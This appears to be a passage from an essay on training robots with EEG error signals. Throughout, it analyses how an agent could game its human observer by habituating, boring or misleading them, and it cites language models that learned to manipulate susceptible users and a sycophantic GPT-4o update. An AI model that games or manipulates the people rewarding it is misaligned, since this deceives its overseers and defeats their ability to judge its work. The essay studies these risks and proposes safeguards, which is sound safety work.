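| Simulated arm of Kim and colleagues | People in stored recordings | 150,000 steps | Added to the task reward | The task reward |

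The agents with a live observer stopped learning early, while the others continued for longer. Even 100 moves give the robot arm only about two tries at each combination of position and move, because it has thirteen positions and up to four moves in each. Two tries are hardly enough for a fault to become familiar.

Gaming is harder to detect when the decoder is fixed. In most of these systems, engineers fit the decoder once and don't update it. If the person's responses fade, the decoder detects fewer errors, and the reward record looks just as it would if the agent had improved.

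Something similar may have happened briefly in the guessing game. The decoder's accuracy fell from 84 per cent in the first run to 77 per cent in the second, then returned to 84 per cent in the last. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that repeating the same task bored people. They could measure the fall only because people also pressed a key to record each guess. The third run had no key presses, so the decoder's accuracy in that run is unknown.

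### The conditions for gaming

An agent can accustom its observer to a fault only if the observer is present and their reactions can change. Boredom and mental workload can affect those reactions, as well as expectations. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot explored a large virtual maze and took an unexpected direction in 30 per cent of trials. In the second half, some participants became bored and their ErrPs shrank. In another experiment, hard mental arithmetic weakened people's responses to a robot arm's unexpected stops. An agent could lower its penalty by boring its observer or keeping them busy, without making its errors any more predictable.

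If the observer already expects a fault, the agent can exploit it from the start, even if the observer's expectations never change.

Training must also last long enough for the agent to discover that it can gain reward by exploiting the fault. This can happen quickly in a single situation. In the earlier example of the quick, wrong action, the agent broke even on the sixteenth repetition. But an agent that must learn many situations needs many more actions in total, and changes to the task interrupt the process. In the recordings used in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, people introduced a new gesture after about 30 trials, while the robot was still learning the others.

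The weight on the brain signal matters as well. Suppose that the right action earns *G* more from the task than the fault does, but that the decoder's penalty for it is higher by *D*. With a weight of α on the brain signal, the fault pays when

α*D* > *G*

For the familiar fault that the observer expected nine times out of ten, *D* was 0.58. If *G* is 1, the agent gains from committing the fault only when α is above about 1.7. With no task reward, as with the robot arm and the guessing robot, *G* is zero and any positive α is large enough.

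The remaining requirement for gaming to persist is that nobody compares the decoder's outputs with evidence from another source. A task reward also provides such evidence.

### What happened with other kinds of feedback

Krueger and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma tests to show that learning methods can find unintended incentives. They also simulated a system that recommends content to users, in which learners with a strong outer selection process improved their scores partly by changing the users. This result does not require the feedback to be deliberate, so the incentive carries over to ErrPs. The simulation does not show how quickly a real observer would change, because the experimenters programmed the users' reactions.

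*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety training or using a second model to filter the outputs helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

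OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The case fits the condition about weight, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed because the update included several other changes.

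These results apply only partly to ErrPs. A language model can persuade people and infer a good deal about them from what they write, but a robot arm that knows only its own position can do neither. An agent trained on ErrPs also gains less by pleasing someone, because the best it can do is evoke no error response. On the other hand, someone whose brain has stopped responding to a fault cannot decide to respond to it again, whereas a user who realises that a chatbot has been flattering them can start giving it worse ratings.

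The difference between the two kinds of feedback may shrink. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that estimates from EEG how satisfied a person is with a generated image and uses the estimate to guide further generation. Because the system adjusts generation during use, a manipulative strategy has less time to develop than in long training. But satisfaction is easier to manipulate through flattery than a response to errors, and the system favours whatever images seem to produce satisfaction.

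### Calibration with expected errors

Crossed calibration adds two kinds of action that the usual calibration lacks, wrong ones that people expect and right ones that they do not. The two-shell game provides a model for this. If the observer gives the expected actions a probability of 0.8 and the unexpected ones 0.2, the decoder's average outputs for the added actions are

wrong but expected: *w*ₑ + 0.32 *w*ₛ

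right but unexpected: 2.32 *w*ₛ

and the difference is *w*ₑ − 2*w*ₛ. The usual difference is *w*ₑ + 2*w*ₛ, so their average is *w*ₑ. Three decoders that the usual calibration could not distinguish now give different results:

| Weights | Usual difference | Difference in the added actions |
|---|---|---|
| *w*ₑ = 2, *w*ₛ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *w*ₑ = 1, *w*ₛ = 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| *w*ₑ = 0, *w*ₛ = 1 | 2 | −2 |

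An engineer can then train a new decoder on all four kinds of action, weighted equally. Right and wrong actions now both carry 1.32 bits of surprise on average, so surprise no longer helps the decoder tell them apart. If the new decoder's accuracy drops to chance, the old one was probably relying on surprise. This is worth knowing before a robot learns from the old decoder. Crossed calibration addresses both predictable error and the suppression of good surprises, but it may still fail for an action much more surprising than any in the calibration.

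A simple version might use coloured lamps. The robot is right 80 per cent of the time under a green lamp and 20 per cent of the time under a red one. If the lamps appear equally often, unexpected errors (under green) and unexpected correct actions (under red) each make up a tenth of all actions. Collecting 50 examples of each therefore takes about 500 actions, compared with 250 to collect 50 errors at the usual 20 per cent error rate. With a simple cursor that moves every 1.5 seconds, 500 actions take about 13 minutes. In Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game, where 150 rounds took about 20 minutes, 500 would take more than an hour.

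The main risk is that the lamps fail to change what people expect. If the brain keeps only one estimate of the robot's error rate, that estimate will be about 50 per cent, so both differences will equal *w*ₑ and their average will still be correct. But if people keep expecting success under either lamp, both differences will equal *w*ₑ + 2*w*ₛ, and a decoder that responds only to surprise will be mistaken for one that responds to error. The virtual arm that usually missed the glass presents the same problem.

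So the engineer has to check expectations directly. In the slow trials of Albrecht and Bellebaum's shell game, the trick shifted observers' expectations by only about 35 percentage points. If that corresponds to probabilities of 0.675 and 0.325, the surprise terms are about ±1.05*w*ₛ instead of ±2*w*ₛ. Measuring *w*ₛ with the same precision would then take three to four times as many actions.

Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment contains an accidental test of this kind. At the start of each run the robot moved its head at random, so people's guesses were right only a third of the time. If people knew that, a right guess carried 1.58 bits of surprise and a wrong one 0.58, and the difference in the decoder's output was *w*ₑ − *w*ₛ. A decoder that responded only to surprise would have rewarded the wrong movements. Many of the robots learned anyway, which suggests that *w*ₑ was larger than *w*ₛ. People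 may also have been overconfident, since they had guessed more than 95 per cent of the objects correctly during calibration.

Crossed calibration measures the weights at a single point in time. If repetition later weakens the response to error itself, the decoder will miss more errors, no matter how well the engineer balanced the training data.

### Subtracting the surprise

Another approach is to ask observers what they expect, model how surprising each action is for them, and subtract the part due to surprise from the decoder's output. With a perfect model, only the response to error remains, so the penalty for the familiar fault falls from 1.08 to 1 and the penalty for the unexpected right action falls from 1.66 to 0.

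The model need not be perfect. In this example, the observer considers the fault nine times as likely as the right action. With the weights used earlier, the corrected penalty is larger for the fault than for the right action as long as the model assigns the fault more than about 2.25 times the probability of the right action. If the model assigns them equal probabilities, the correction subtracts the same amount from both penalties, and the fault still receives the smaller penalty.

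Such a model is hard to get. Albrecht and Bellebaum used 48 of their 468 trials to ask where the player would point, so about a tenth of the trials produced no reaction to a choice. The answers predicted the early frontal component only weakly (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.02). Hoy and colleagues' result with neutral feedback also suggests that the brain can hold expectations that people do not report.

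Subtraction also creates a new opportunity for gaming. The agent gains whenever the model overestimates the observer's surprise, so it may learn to choose actions that lead to overestimates.

Ehrlich and Cheng (2019), in *A computational model of human decision making and learning*, offer a starting point for such a model. Their simulated person watches the robot's head movements, updates a belief about each object, and guesses once the belief is strong enough. The prediction error is

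δ = *O* − *p*

where *O* is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the person's confidence in the guess. The simulated person then uses δ to revise what each movement means, with separate learning rates after success and failure. Fitted to 15 participants, the model predicted 70 per cent of their guesses on average, where chance would give 33 per cent.

The model could also be used to test for gaming if the chance of detecting an ErrP depended on the size of δ as well as on *O*. Its simulated decoder currently uses only *O*, so a wrong guess is equally likely to produce a negative reward whether the person was confident or had no idea (*w*ₛ = 0 in the two-term model). With this change, researchers could run thousands of games and see whether the robot learned to exploit its observer. The simulations would take few resources, but an hour of data per person is too limited to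 show much about how expectations develop over months.

### Relying on the parts that follow correctness

If one component varies with correctness and another with surprise, the engineer can give the decoder only the one that varies with correctness. In the arrow experiment, the engineer would keep the oERN and discard the oPe.

Decoding from the oERN alone is less accurate. If the components are independent and equally noisy, as assumed earlier, the oERN supplied only about a tenth of the total separation. A decoder that was 80 per cent accurate with both components would then be about 60 per cent accurate with the oERN alone, and an agent would need roughly thirteen times as many judgements to learn equally reliably. The loss may be smaller in other tasks, such as the guessing game, where the negative peak near 300 milliseconds and the positive peak near 400 separated errors from correct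 guesses about equally well.

No component is a safe choice in every task. The letter experiment found no significant oERN, and in the shell game the frontal negativity mostly followed expectation. Engineers would therefore have to use crossed calibration to choose components for each task, and probably for each person. Attention would still be a problem, since boredom can weaken responses to both error and surprise.

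### New observers

Replacing the observer regularly protects against induced habituation, because a newcomer has not had time to get used to the robot's faults. It also protects against predictable error if people learned to expect the fault by watching this robot, but not if everyone expects the fault from similar machines. Replacement may make the suppression of good surprises worse, because an unusual but efficient movement is most surprising to someone who has never seen it.

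Each newcomer normally needs their own decoder, and training one took 25 minutes on average with the robot arm. Decoders trained on other people could avoid this step. In their November study, Kim and colleagues trained the decoder for each of their twelve people on recordings from the other eleven. Achanccaray and colleagues point out that people who have never worked with robots may respond to an emergency differently from real operators.

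A less demanding option is to rotate a fixed group of observers. Suppose ten people take turns, one action each, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Each person sees only a tenth of the faults, so the quick, wrong action that broke even after 16 repetitions now needs about 160. A discount factor of 0.95 made those repetitions worthwhile with a single observer. With ten, each person's next reaction is ten actions away, so the agent weights it by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, which is far too low. The agent would need a discount factor of about 0.995.

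Krueger and colleagues tested a related method, in which several learners keep swapping environments so that none stays with the data it has influenced. With swapping, both population-based training and Q-learning passed tests they had sometimes failed. But if one robot serves the whole group, rotation only delays habituation, because everyone eventually gets used to the same faults. Rotation is also weaker if the agent can recognise people, because it might then single some of them out, as the language models did with 2 per cent of users.

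### Freezing a learned reward

The agent cannot accustom people to its faults if they never watch it. The main method of Xu and colleagues has this advantage because the agent trained on a fixed model of people's reactions to prepared attempts. Freezing the decoder alone would not have given this protection, because a live person's reactions can still change.

A frozen reward model keeps any flaws in the original reactions. If the observers already expected a fault, or a good move startled them, the reward for that behavior will stay wrong. The model also has to extrapolate to situations that the 10 or 20 prepared attempts did not include, and a capable agent may find some where the predicted reward is too high. Collecting new reactions to the trained agent would correct some of these mistakes, but would also give the observers time to get used to the agent.

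### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

If the task has a reliable reward of its own, the brain signal can help the agent learn faster without changing what it ultimately learns. Ng, Harada and Russell gave the condition in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ must have the form

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, called the potential, is a number that depends only on the state. Over a whole episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent cannot change the first, and the engineer sets the last to zero, so every policy gains or loses the same total.

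Suppose a robot earns 10 points for the unforeseen faster route and 9 for the usual one. Subtracting the raw penalties from the earlier example, 2.16 and 0.21, leaves 7.84 and 8.79, so the robot prefers the usual route. The engineer could instead use a potential Φ of −2 halfway along the faster route, −0.2 halfway along the usual one, and 0 at the start and the goal. Without discounting, the robot regains at the goal what it lost at the halfway point, 2 points on the faster route or 0.2 on the usual one, so the totals stay at 10 and 9.

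A raw penalty for each action fails the condition because it depends on the action taken, and the agent never gets the points back. A raw bonus can be just as harmful. In their July study, Kim and colleagues added a reward based on 1 − *p*, which is never negative. In a task that ends on success, an agent could then earn more by hovering harmlessly near the goal than by reaching it.

Xu and colleagues' learned reward does not fully meet the condition either. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the preference value that their model gives to an action, and *V*(*s*) is the highest such value in that state, the added reward can be written as

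[*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)] + [*V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′)]

The second bracket has the required form, with Φ = −*V*. The first bracket is zero for the action the observer seems to like best, but it still penalises every other action. The method is safe in the long run mainly because the weight on this reward falls towards zero.

Another way to keep the brain signal out of the objective is to use it only for exploration. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola et al., 2019) describes a robot whose behaviour during training blends a policy that avoids negative feedback with one that learns from the task reward. The brain signal therefore affects what the robot tries but not what counts as success. A biased signal can still slow learning by steering the robot away from good actions that people find surprising.

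Both methods require a task reward that is already correct. ErrPs are often used because no such reward exists, as when only the owner of a prosthetic arm knows what they are reaching for. In that case, there is no task reward to define the best policy, so a reward designed to leave that policy unchanged has nothing to preserve.

### Spot checks

A checker can also deliberately judge a random sample of the agent's actions. The sample must include actions that evoked no ErrP, because familiar faults would be among them. If 5 per cent of these actions are faulty and the checker recognises every fault, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the decoder reports fewer errors each week while the checker finds as many as before, the brain responses are probably fading.

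The checker needs time to judge each move. In the button-press experiment by Xu and colleagues, active participants marked 53 per cent of wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, but only 22 per cent when it moved every half second. Most said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per move. A checker who catches only 53 per cent of faults would need 111 checks to have the same chance of finding a fault, which would take under six minutes at three seconds each.

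Deliberate judgement can also make up for a poor decoder. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot that chose where to drill while a system monitored its supervisor's ErrPs and hand gestures in parallel. In a test with two people, ErrP detection was only about 54 per cent accurate, yet the robot ended up at the correct target 97.3 per cent of the time. Most of the corrections presumably came from the gestures.

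For a robot without a task reward, random checks seem the most worthwhile of these safeguards, since they can reveal a fading response whether the cause is expectation, habituation or boredom. But they do not correct the reward, so someone has to act on the results. Before OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other measurements looked good.

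### The observer's own standard

Even if the safeguards work perfectly, so that the decoder responds only to error and the response never fades, the decoder will still respond to whatever the observer considers an error.

In the guessing game, Ehrlich and Cheng labelled a round as an error whenever the light did not match the person's guess, whether the robot had given false feedback or the person had guessed wrong. In the second case, the robot could receive −1 during learning for truthfully revealing its choice. This did no harm, because a program had chosen the object beforehand and the robot could learn only how to move its head. If the robot had also been free to learn which object to announce, it could have avoided almost every penalty by reading the key press and announcing the object the person had guessed.

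That would be gaming without surprise or habituation. Crossed calibration would not prevent it, because the decoder would be right that the person saw no error. The program could please a new observer just as easily. The same person would also find nothing wrong in a spot check, because the announcement would always confirm what they believed. Only a record of the object the program originally chose would expose the gaming.

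This limit matters little for the owner of a prosthetic arm, but it matters a good deal for a passenger whose car brakes for a pedestrian the passenger hasn't seen. Using more expert observers would help, as would showing them what the machine's sensors detect before it acts, because they would then judge its actions with better information. But a surgeon watching a robot may see nothing wrong with a movement that causes a complication days later, and in that case a recording of the surgeon's brain in the second after the movement can't show that it was harmful.
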